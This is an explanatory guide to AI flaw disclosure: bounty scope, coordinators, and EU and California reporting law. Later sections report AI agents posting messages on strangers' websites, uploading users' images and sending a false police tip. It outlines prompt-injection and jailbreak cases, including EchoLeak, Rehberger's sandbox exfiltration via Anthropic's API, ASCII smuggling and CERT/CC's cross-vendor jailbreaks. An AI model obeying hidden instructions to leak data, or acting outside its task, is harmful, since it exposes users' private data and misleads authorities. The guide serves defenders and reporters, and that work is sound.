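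Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, reject the argument as it applies to jailbreaks. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both work with people who find jailbreaks and would benefit from better reporting channels, but they also have direct experience of reporting jailbreaks.

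The two sides seem to mean different things by a fix. A provider can train a filter to recognise one kind of jailbreak, but the model would still answer if a new wording got past the filter. Security teams routinely accept such partial protection. A hallucination like the solvent answer is harder to filter, because the filter would have to be better at chemistry than the model. The lack of a direct fix is therefore a stronger reason for excluding hallucinations than for excluding jailbreaks.

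Google also argued in 2024 that any model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and that stopping them all may be impossible. Its bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and Google could not find good rules for deciding when two jailbreaks were the same. Research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite for their own side also supports Google's argument. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. At $5,000 each, 200 such jailbreaks would cost a provider $1 million, and many might exploit the same weakness.

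This is an objection to paying for each jailbreak. Google could still collect the reports and look for a shared technique. It said in 2024 that it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which would pay for the work without Google having to decide who reported a jailbreak first.

Attackers can phrase a hidden instruction in endless ways too, but an agent has a limited number of ways to send data out. Restricting the chemistry assistant's email tool therefore blocks every instruction that relies on it, including new ones.

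### The outcome test and EchoLeak

The recipient can avoid many of these arguments by looking at the result of a fault. Under the outcome test, a fault is a vulnerability if it breaks a security boundary, whatever mechanism the attacker used. Piao and colleagues explain that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

Microsoft (2023) built a similar test into its severity ratings when it added categories for AI. One category, inference manipulation, covers ways to manipulate a model's response without changing the model. Microsoft rates these faults by their security impact and assesses problems with content separately.

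The security company Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an outsider could send an email containing instructions for the assistant. Copilot could then retrieve other private data and put it into a web request that the attacker could observe. The attack used indirect prompt injection, which some vendors exclude by name, but the result was an ordinary data leak.

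Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier. Its entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The entry has a tag for products that exist only as a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft still published a record, which OpenAI generally does not do for flaws on its own servers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* contains a later Microsoft entry for another information leak in the same product.

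Even under the outcome test, organisations can disagree about how severe a fault is. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, scored it at 7.5. Both judged that the attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to act, but only Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the faulty component and that the attacker could alter some data. Microsoft repaired the service and reported no known attacks on customers.

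Security teams can use the test to sort reports quickly, and finders can use it to word them, but it is a poor guide to importance. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon may not break a security boundary, and the solvent answer does not break one either. Under this test, both would rank below a minor leak of one user's settings.

The test also makes the status of a model's weakness depend on what other people have built. A model that obeys hidden text breaks no boundary in an application that only displays summaries, but it becomes part of a vulnerability when a developer adds an email tool. A provider that waits for a leak before taking the weakness seriously will start work only after the weakness has become dangerous. A finder who reports the leak to a developer should therefore also report the model's behaviour to the provider, even if the developer can fix the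 leak alone.

### Proposals to cover more than security

Cattell and colleagues want a parallel system for model behaviour, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of the model. Their proposal has four main parts:

- The vendor publishes a document that states what the model is for, what it is not for and its known limits.
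- The scope can grow to include common uses that the vendor did not foresee.
- An independent panel settles disputes between vendors and reporters.
- Software checks automatically whether a reported problem reproduces.

Users can cite the published document to rebut a vendor's claim that a model is behaving as expected. If a tutoring company says its chatbot gives safe guidance on first-year laboratory work, the fume-hood answer contradicts that statement, and the student does not have to prove a security breach. However, the vendor writes the document and could promise so little that nothing counts as a flaw. Expanding the scope is meant to prevent this. If thousands of students use a general chatbot for laboratory questions, the company could not dismiss a fault report just because it had never mentioned chemistry.

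Cattell and colleagues also give an example in which disclosure helps before a fix exists. An auditor confirms that a model treats several demographic groups equally, and somebody later finds that it is biased against a group the auditor never tested. Members of that group can be more cautious about the model's decisions, the vendor can start correcting the model, and the auditor can test more groups next time.

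In September 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a narrower proposal. Their paper, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far the methods of vulnerability disclosure can help with safeguard bypasses, which are ways around the protections meant to stop a model doing harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies broadly welcomed crowdsourced searches for bypasses and thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful.

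The two bodies distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes and suggest principles for running both. Professional Security reports that the principles draw on the institute's experience as a judge in a public contest to attack AI agents, among other work. The two bodies also warn that organisations without the right groundwork may not handle reports properly. They did not settle how open the programmes should be, and Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, says the NCSC put that question to researchers.

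The British proposal would cover a jailbreak but not the solvent answer, because the model got its chemistry wrong without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The flaw system of Cattell and colleagues could cover both, but it would also bring in many more reports that someone would have to check.

### The cost of checking reports

Behaviour reports take a long time to check. If a failure occurs in 10% of attempts, a reviewer needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At two minutes per reply, checking one report takes about an hour, before anyone looks for a cause. Software could run the attempts, but a chemist would still have to read the replies to spot a false statement about a solvent. Reports that lack detail are even harder to check. In the consultations that Longpre and colleagues held, reporters wanted short, simple forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to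 investigate.

AI-written reports have made the problem worse for every kind of fault. Duplicate reports to Google have risen fifteenfold since 2023, and the company says the average report is now three times as long. If duplicates have lengthened by the same factor, its reviewers receive about 45 times as much duplicate text as in 2023. Google still regards AI agents as a normal part of the work and plans to help them write better reports.

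Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can submit and imposes a 30-day wait, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which is based on Financial Times reporting. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. The Italian startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find a serious flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but could not report it because Apple had blocked it from submitting more reports. Apple later contacted the company.

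Bynario's flaw was a conventional one in installed software, so excluding model behaviour would not have prevented the backlog that kept it out. Its report also came from work with an AI tool, so a ban on AI-assisted reports would exclude real findings as well as invented ones. Some vendors in the Edinburgh study instead ask reporters to disclose any use of AI. That may help reviewers, although a careless reporter could easily omit the disclosure.

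The best argument for a separate channel is still the time it takes to sort reports. If 500 people report false answers to the address that receives reports of leaked data, the next report of a leak may sit unread for days. A separate team can group the false answers by subject and look for patterns, which is more useful than replying to each as though it were a bug.

### Reporting, payment and publication

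Three questions about the same fault can have different answers: whether a provider should accept reports of it, whether the provider should pay for those reports, and whether anyone should publish them. People who argue about jailbreaks and bug bounties often treat these questions as one.

| Fault | Accept a report? | Pay for it? | Publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False advice about the solvent | Yes | No | Yes, immediately, so that teachers can warn students |
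| Universal jailbreak for biological weapons | Yes | Yes, under a defined test | In outline, after a fix |
| Hidden text that makes an agent leak data | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a fix |
| Chatbot swears when a user asks it to | Yes, through the feedback button | No | The user may, but few people need to know |

Providers have good reason to accept reports even when no direct fix exists, because they can't measure a problem that nobody can report to them. Providing an address is not enough, though. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, the company behind Grok, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

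Paying for reports requires stricter rules because money gives people a reason to split one finding into several reports or exaggerate its effects. SecurityWeek quotes Google saying that a reward programme is not "the right format" for content problems. This is hard to dispute for hallucinations, since a bounty on false answers would pay people to keep asking a model obscure questions until it got one wrong.

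Providers can pay for reports of model behaviour if they define success in advance. In OpenAI's permanent biological programme, a jailbreak succeeds only if it defeats a fixed set of safety challenges. Vendors also don't always pay less for AI faults than for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

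Whether to publish a fault depends on who could use the information. Teachers can act on a warning about the solvent, but an attacker gains nothing from it. The full text of a weapons jailbreak is useful mainly to attackers until the provider has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object to agreements that keep participants silent even after a fix. They would let providers keep the prompts and harmful replies secret, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed.

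Paid programmes often require secrecy. Google says of its own bounties, "we buy bugs, not silence", although it requires time for a repair before it will pay. OpenAI and Anthropic both require non-disclosure agreements in their paid biological programmes. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without such an agreement and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Participants may also report the same jailbreak to other companies whose models it affects. The agreements for the paid programmes do not clearly allow this, so someone paid by one company for a jailbreak may be unsure whether they can warn the others.

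## What to do when a report is refused, unanswered or concerns several providers

If a provider closes a report or ignores it, the finder can take these steps, usually in this order:

1. Ask for the reason and restate the harm.
2. Try the provider's other channel.
3. Go to a coordinator.
4. Warn the developers whose applications the flaw affects.
5. Publish, leaving out whatever an attacker would need.

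More people learn about the flaw with almost every step, and the finder can't undo that, so it makes sense to start with the provider. The order changes if harm is already happening. If the chemistry assistant is emailing marks to a stranger, the finder should tell the college the same day, because its developer can switch off the email tool whatever the provider decides about the model.

### Asking for the reason and trying again

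Reviewers may close a report because they couldn't reproduce the fault, had seen it before, thought the harm too small or decided that the rules exclude it. More test results may persuade a reviewer who couldn't reproduce the fault, but not one who thinks the report belongs to another team. The finder should therefore ask which rule the reviewer applied. If the report is a duplicate, it's also worth asking whether the earlier one is still open.

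The restated report should begin with what an attacker gains and name a part that somebody could change. For example, "The default network setting lets an outsider receive a user's files" names a setting that could be changed, while "The model obeys hidden text in documents" describes a weakness that every provider already knows about. Asking again takes a few days at most. One restatement is usually enough to find out whether the reviewer can change the rules, which avoids a long argument with one who can't.

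If one channel refuses a report, the team behind another may apply different rules. OpenAI's safety and security teams can move a report between their two bounties, so the finder may not need to do anything. At Anthropic, someone whose HackerOne report is refused can write to usersafety@anthropic.com. They should include the first report's number and the reason it was closed, since the second team will probably ask the first about it. They should also say if they still consider the fault a security flaw. Unpaid channels often come with no promise of a reply, however, so a serious report can sit in one for weeks.

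Finders should limit how long they wait for a reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to acknowledge security reports within three business days, so after a week without a reply the finder can assume that something went wrong and send the report again by another route. If a second week passes without a reply, contacting a coordinator is a reasonable next step. A volunteer who built a study tool may deserve longer, unless people are being harmed in the meantime.

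### A refusal that Anthropic reversed

In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes a report he sent to Anthropic through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Claude could run code in a sandbox, which by default could reach only a short list of internet addresses, mainly for installing software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API. An attacker could hide instructions in a document, and when a user asked Claude to summarise it, Claude would collect private data, such as an earlier conversation, and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes.

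Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered this a model safety issue. That view had some merit. The attack worked only because the model followed instructions in a stranger's text, which no provider has fully prevented. Anthropic had also warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

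Rehberger argued that the fault lay in the default network setting. Users might well assume that a setting called "Package managers only" would stop their data from getting out. He suggested changing the sandbox rather than the model, so that Claude could communicate only with the user's own account. He published his findings without the exact text of the hidden instructions. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic contacted him after publication to say that such flaws are in scope. Rehberger dates the contact to 30 October and says that Anthropic blamed a "process hiccup" for the closure of his report.

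Rehberger had the better case. The attack moved one customer's data into another customer's account, which breaches a security boundary whatever part the model played. A warning in the documentation is weak protection, because few people who ask for a summary will read the code that Claude runs. He may not have needed to publish to win the argument, though. Anthropic changed its mind within five days of the report, and a firm reply on HackerOne might have had the same effect.

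Rehberger's testing also shows how easily a reviewer can miss this kind of fault. The attack worked on his first attempt, then failed for some time until he changed the instructions. A reviewer who tried the original instructions during that period would have seen Claude refuse. In its later message, Anthropic confirmed only that it accepts such reports, and Rehberger's update does not mention a fix.

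### A refusal that Google kept to

Google held to its decision not to fix Gemini's weakness to "ASCII smuggling". In this attack, someone adds characters to a text, and the model can read them but people can't see them on the screen. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that a researcher showed such text could make Gemini give users false information and lead them to malicious websites. Google classed this as social engineering, meaning the deception of a person rather than a flaw in software. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that DeepSeek and Grok had the same weakness.

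Google has a point, since in this demonstration Gemini only displayed a false message and the user still had to visit the website. An attacker could put the same message in an ordinary email, but people can judge that email for themselves. When the text is invisible, the email looks harmless and the false message comes from the reader's own assistant. Google has also tied Gemini closely to Workspace, where people often receive messages and invitations from strangers.

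The case for a repair is stronger here than for most prompt injection because it doesn't require changing the model. Software can remove the invisible characters before the text reaches the model, though this would also break a few emoji that use them. Any developer can do this without waiting for the provider, so warning developers may achieve more here than sending Google a third message.

The finder could also check whether the same method causes a harm that Google's AI programme pays for. If hidden characters made Gemini send out a test user's files, that would justify a new report with a new title. If they only produced a false summary, the finder should not claim more than that.

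### Taking the report to a coordinator

A coordinator can pass a report to its contacts inside companies and can also test the claim. CERT/CC is the best-known coordinator in the United States. European Union law requires every member state to name a national team as a coordinator, so a finder there can start with that team.

Suppose a finder writes to a provider on 1 March, tries again on 8 March and goes to CERT/CC on 15 March. If CERT/CC first tries to reach the provider on 17 March, its usual 45-day wait before publication ends on 1 May. The finder gets a neutral witness and a publication date, but gives up some control over the timing and wording. CERT/CC may also decline the case, and it can't make a provider repair anything.

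Coordinators sometimes accept reports of faults that bounty programmes exclude. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that confused the model about which period of history it was discussing. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their prompt with a warning that it broke the rules, but still answered it. This finding is more useful than a copy of the forbidden answer because it suggests that a filter recognised the prompt but did not stop the reply.

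CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. CERT/CC also published an OpenAI spokesperson's thanks for the disclosure, credited the finder, Dave Kuszmar, and gave the case a public number. OpenAI generally doesn't give jailbreaks a bounty or a CVE identifier, so Kuszmar probably got a better public record from CERT/CC than he could have from OpenAI.

### Flaws that carry over between models

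The same attack often works on several companies' models. Providers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach a model to refuse, so wording that gets past one model may get past others. Providers can also share a flaw because they made the same design choice. In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in the way OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carried a model's hidden reasoning from one API call to the next. Researchers used it to recover that reasoning from session logs, along with secrets such as passwords. When many applications run on one model, a weakness in that model may appear in all of them.

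When a flaw affects several providers and the finder tells only one, that provider's fix or announcement can reveal the flaw and may put the other providers' customers at risk. It is better to write to all of them in the same week, propose the same publication date and tell each one who else knows. Each report needs its own count of attempts and successes, because an attack that succeeds 80% of the time on one model may succeed 5% of the time on another.

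A coordinator can take over most of this work. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers one jailbreak that affected eight services and another that affected seven of them. Kuszmar reported the first and Jacob Liddle the second. Both relied on changing the frame of the conversation, and almost identical wording worked on every affected service. CERT/CC published its report on 25 April 2025, and the list of companies in it shows how much notice each had.

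| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Statement in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April 2025 | 17 | None |

Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but the list has no entry for Microsoft.

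DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, which is the usual objection to treating jailbreaks as security flaws. It added that the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in the reporter's example were hallucinations, so nothing had leaked. DeepSeek may well be right about the leak, but its reply doesn't fix the jailbreak. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own and was more concerned that both worked on so many services.

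It is hard to tell from CERT/CC's record who fixed what. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but its vendor list contains only DeepSeek's statement. The list marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the main text names DeepSeek among the services affected by both. In the earlier ChatGPT case, OpenAI's words appear in the text, but the list has no statement from the company. Companies may have replied by a route that the list does not capture. In the machine-readable version of that earlier notice, Cullen, who wrote both notices for CERT/CC, explains that they are limited advisories, which mainly identify companies and not specific products. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular model is still vulnerable has to ask the provider or run the test again.

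Even so, seven companies received a private warning, and the public got one description of a shared weakness instead of seven partial ones. Two volunteers writing to seven companies would have struggled to achieve this.

### Warning developers

The finder of a fault should ask the provider to warn developers before trying to do it alone. The provider knows who its customers are and can email them all, while the finder can identify only the developers of applications they happen to have seen.

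Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and the provider's rules may forbid the finder from telling anyone. A good warning contains only the information the developer needs to fix the problem. For example, the chemistry assistant's developer can act on "Limit the addresses your assistant can email" without seeing the hidden text that would exploit the fault. If the developer wants proof, the finder can offer a harmless test page.

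Warnings matter most for software that customers install or configure, since the provider can't fix those copies right away. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked the three companies' agents in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic tasks on people's code. He used prompt injection to steal access keys or tokens in each case. Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, so people on older versions did not learn that they were at risk.

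The companies did accept these reports. Because an advisory tells attackers where to look, a company can reasonably wait until a repair is ready before publishing one. After that, the risk is a poor reason to stay silent, because attackers can study the new version and work out what changed, while customers who see no warning have little reason to update. If the company publishes nothing, the finder can ask it for a CVE identifier and, if it refuses, take the request to one of the organisations that the CVE Program appoints as a last resort.

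### Publishing without the dangerous detail

Publishing a report lets users protect themselves and may lead the provider to reconsider it. Rehberger has often done this. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed a series of Rehberger's posts about prompt injection and found that companies had fixed some of the flaws. In "an alarming number of cases", Willison wrote, they had not done so within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger gave them, so Rehberger published the flaws before they were fixed.

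mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) goes further and questions whether people should report every successful prompt injection privately at all. Blocking one prompt protects hardly anyone, on this view, because researchers will find another, often the same day. Private reports then give users a false sense of security.

This argument is convincing when a report describes only another wording that makes a model obey hidden text, but less so when it identifies a path that the provider can close. In Rehberger's case, an attacker could easily replace the wording, but the data still had to leave through Anthropic's API, which Anthropic could restrict. A finder can keep the path private for a fixed period and still openly discuss the general weakness, which is already public.

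The published account should name the product, the dates, the harm and anything users can switch off. It should also give the provider's reason for refusing, in the provider's own words where possible. The finder should leave out the text of the working attack, other people's data and any step readers don't need in order to protect themselves. Withholding is a matter of degree. Rehberger withheld his exact instructions but described the route closely enough that a skilled attacker could perhaps rebuild the attack. For a jailbreak that gives weapons instructions, even an outline of the method may be too much.

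A refusal does not necessarily free the finder to publish the report, because OpenAI and Anthropic may still expect confidentiality until they agree to publication. The finder can therefore be ineligible for payment but possibly still bound by the programme's confidentiality rules.

When a provider refuses a report, the finder's best option is to ask directly whether it objects to publication. The finder could write that the provider has closed the report as out of scope, that they plan to publish on 1 June without the working text, and that they would like any objection by 15 May. A written "no objection" settles the matter. If the provider doesn't reply, the finder still doesn't have permission, but can show that they gave notice.

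A researcher who publishes against the rules may lose a reward, an account or the safe harbour. Even if the safe harbour still applies, it doesn't bind a public prosecutor or another company whose service the researcher accessed. A non-disclosure agreement is stricter because it is a contract and normally remains in force after a provider refuses a report. It may even prevent the researcher from going to a coordinator. Before signing one, a researcher should ask for an exception that covers coordinators, regulators and other affected providers. A student or employee should also speak to their institution's legal office before publishing, since the provider may complain to the institution first.

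### Proposals for a shared system

Much of this trouble arises because each provider has its own form and rules, and nobody is responsible for telling the other providers about a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. The first is a standard flaw report, with agreed rules of conduct for researchers, so that recipients can reproduce and sort reports more easily. The second is for providers to open disclosure programmes that cover far more than security and include a legal safe harbour. The third is a centre that would distribute each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The paper cites jailbreaks that transfer between providers as a reason for urgency.

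Providers have made most progress on the disclosure programmes. Since the paper appeared, Google has opened its AI programme and OpenAI has opened its safety bounty, but both still exclude ordinary jailbreaks. The standard report seems further off, because the forms that Longpre and a partly different group compared in 2026 still varied widely.

CERT/CC is still the closest thing to the proposed centre for distributing reports, but it takes only some cases. Anthropic lets participants in its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 tell other affected companies. This helps, but the finder still has to contact them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), providers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give developers, users and third parties clear channels for reporting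 incidents. This commitment covers only serious incidents.

A central body would need people to check reports from every provider's users, and checking is already the slowest part of the process. It would also hold details of unrepaired flaws in all the leading models, which attackers would want to steal. It would be a less attractive target if it forwarded reports and deleted the working text once the recipients had it.

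### Public routes

Public bodies seldom repair a fault themselves, and most accept only one kind of complaint, so it helps to check whether a case fits before filling in the form.

| Route | Who can use it | What the case must involve | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near-harm involving an AI system | A public record |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | A "critical safety incident" | Possible review and referral, in confidence |
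| EU AI Office, Article 89 | Businesses and people who build AI systems on a general-purpose model | A breach of the rules for such models | Investigation, orders and fines |
| EU AI Office, Article 85 | Anyone | A breach of the AI Act by certain AI systems' providers or deployers | Examination or referral to a national authority |
| Data protection authority | The person whose data it is | A breach of data protection law | Investigation, orders and fines |

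**The AI Incident Database** relies heavily on news reports, so a finder normally needs a published article or post to submit. Its editors group reports of the same event. If the solvent advice injured a student and a local newspaper covered it, the incident would be a suitable entry. The database has no power over providers, but researchers use it to count failures, so an entry may influence later decisions about what companies should accept.

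**California** has the highest threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services has to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal, which accepts both kinds of report in confidence. The law covers four kinds of incident:

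- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The reporting rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

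None of the chemistry course's four faults comes close to qualifying. Even a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably not qualify until it led to harm. If a case qualifies, the report needs only the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the sender may never learn the outcome. From 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

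SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model, and the report must include a way for people to contact the developer. This contact is worth trying when a finder has had no answer from the usual addresses.

**The complaints channel under Article 89 of the EU AI Act** is for downstream providers, who build an AI system on a general-purpose model. A tutoring company that sells a chatbot based on someone else's model qualifies, but a student or school that only uses the chatbot does not. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits complaints to matters under Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, such as documentation, copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, risk assessment and cybersecurity.

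The solvent answer is therefore not a ground for complaint by itself. The tutoring company would have grounds if it asked for the documentation that Article 53 requires and the model's provider never supplied it. The company would have to explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and preferably attach evidence, then email the signed form to the AI Office. It can write in any official EU language but can't complain anonymously. The AI Office can demand information from a model's provider, test the model and require changes. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

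**Article 85 of the EU AI Act** lets any person or organisation complain if they have reason to think that someone has broken the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* takes these complaints only for systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. Broadly, these include products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a provider's own chatbot. Complaints about most other systems belong with a national market surveillance authority, and the AI Office can forward one if the complainant agrees. Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider or deployer may be able to use a separate whistleblower tool, which does allow anonymity.

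**Data protection authorities** are the most practical route for many ordinary users, because a complaint requires neither a catastrophe nor knowledge of AI law. In the European Union, people can complain to the authority where they live, where they work or where the breach took place. The student whose marks went to a stranger could do so, as could the customer whose text appeared in the titration answer, if it contained personal data. The authority can order changes and impose fines. It has up to three months to tell the person about progress, so a complaint can help hold an organisation to account but is too slow to stop a leak.

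### Incidents that providers must report themselves

Providers have their own duties to report incidents to governments, with deadlines that don't apply to finders. A finder can't assume that a provider's report covers the finder's case.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
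| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Normally 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers of the same models as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

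The two European duties concern "serious incidents". For high-risk systems, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The threshold is much lower than California's, since serious harm to one person can be enough.

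Article 55 already applies, and the code of practice sets its short reporting deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's position that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less nervous about reporting early.

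Article 73 will take longer to have practical effect. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for rules on the listed high-risk uses, which include education, and 2 August 2028 for rules on AI in regulated products.

In California, only the Attorney General can sue over a missed report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under that clause for failing to.

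New York's duty begins on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final law covers the same models as California's. The law also requires the state to give the public a way to submit reports, but as in California, officials may choose whether to review these reports.

California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can also start when a developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a finder's report could supply those facts. If the case is serious enough to fall under the law, the finder should keep proof of what they sent and when, because a provider that closed the report as out of scope may later have to explain when it learned of the incident.

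## What to do when a provider's agent has acted on your system

In 2026, some website owners found that a language model they had never chosen to use had left messages on their sites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used ten websites as message boards, in addition to a German wiki that was already known. The ten included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal websites of Polish technology workers. An owner in this position has no account with the provider and no prompt or setting to correct.

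If the agent is still active or has reached private data, the owner should block its access immediately. Otherwise, the owner should save the evidence first, because people who find a page full of junk are likely to delete it.

### What to save

The owner should copy the server logs, the text or files the agent left, the edit history of any page it changed and the records of any account it used. Each copy needs a date and a time zone so the provider can match it with its own records.

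Edit histories can be especially useful for recovering deleted pages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the German site DSEwiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history.

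Spam folders can hold evidence too. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. A filter marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the site's records. If the site had emptied its spam folder every month, the police would have had only Anthropic's account of what the tip said.

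Many small sites keep logs for about 30 days, which is too short when a provider may take nearly three months to contact the owner. Six months would be safer. But logs contain visitors' network addresses, which can be personal data, so the owner should set a deletion date and keep to it.

Messages that agents leave for other agents may contain instructions. If the system's owner pastes them into an AI assistant for a summary, the assistant could follow those instructions, which is called indirect prompt injection, so it should have no tools or access to accounts. The messages may also include passwords or links to other people's systems, which the owner should save but not use.

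Sometimes the material an agent leaves on your system belongs to another victim. OpenAI found 53 cases in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating* (Tom's Hardware). The owner of such a site should hide the image from the public and keep a restricted copy only until OpenAI has identified the image.

### What logs can show about the provider

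A web server's log normally records the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the "user agent", a name that the visiting software gives for itself. Anyone can put any name in that field, so the word "OpenAI" there is weak evidence that OpenAI sent the request, and its absence doesn't rule out OpenAI's involvement.

A network address is harder to fake, but it often belongs to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. Some providers publish the addresses their official web crawlers use. A matching address is strong evidence that the activity came from the provider's service, but it may not show whether the provider's staff or a customer set the task.

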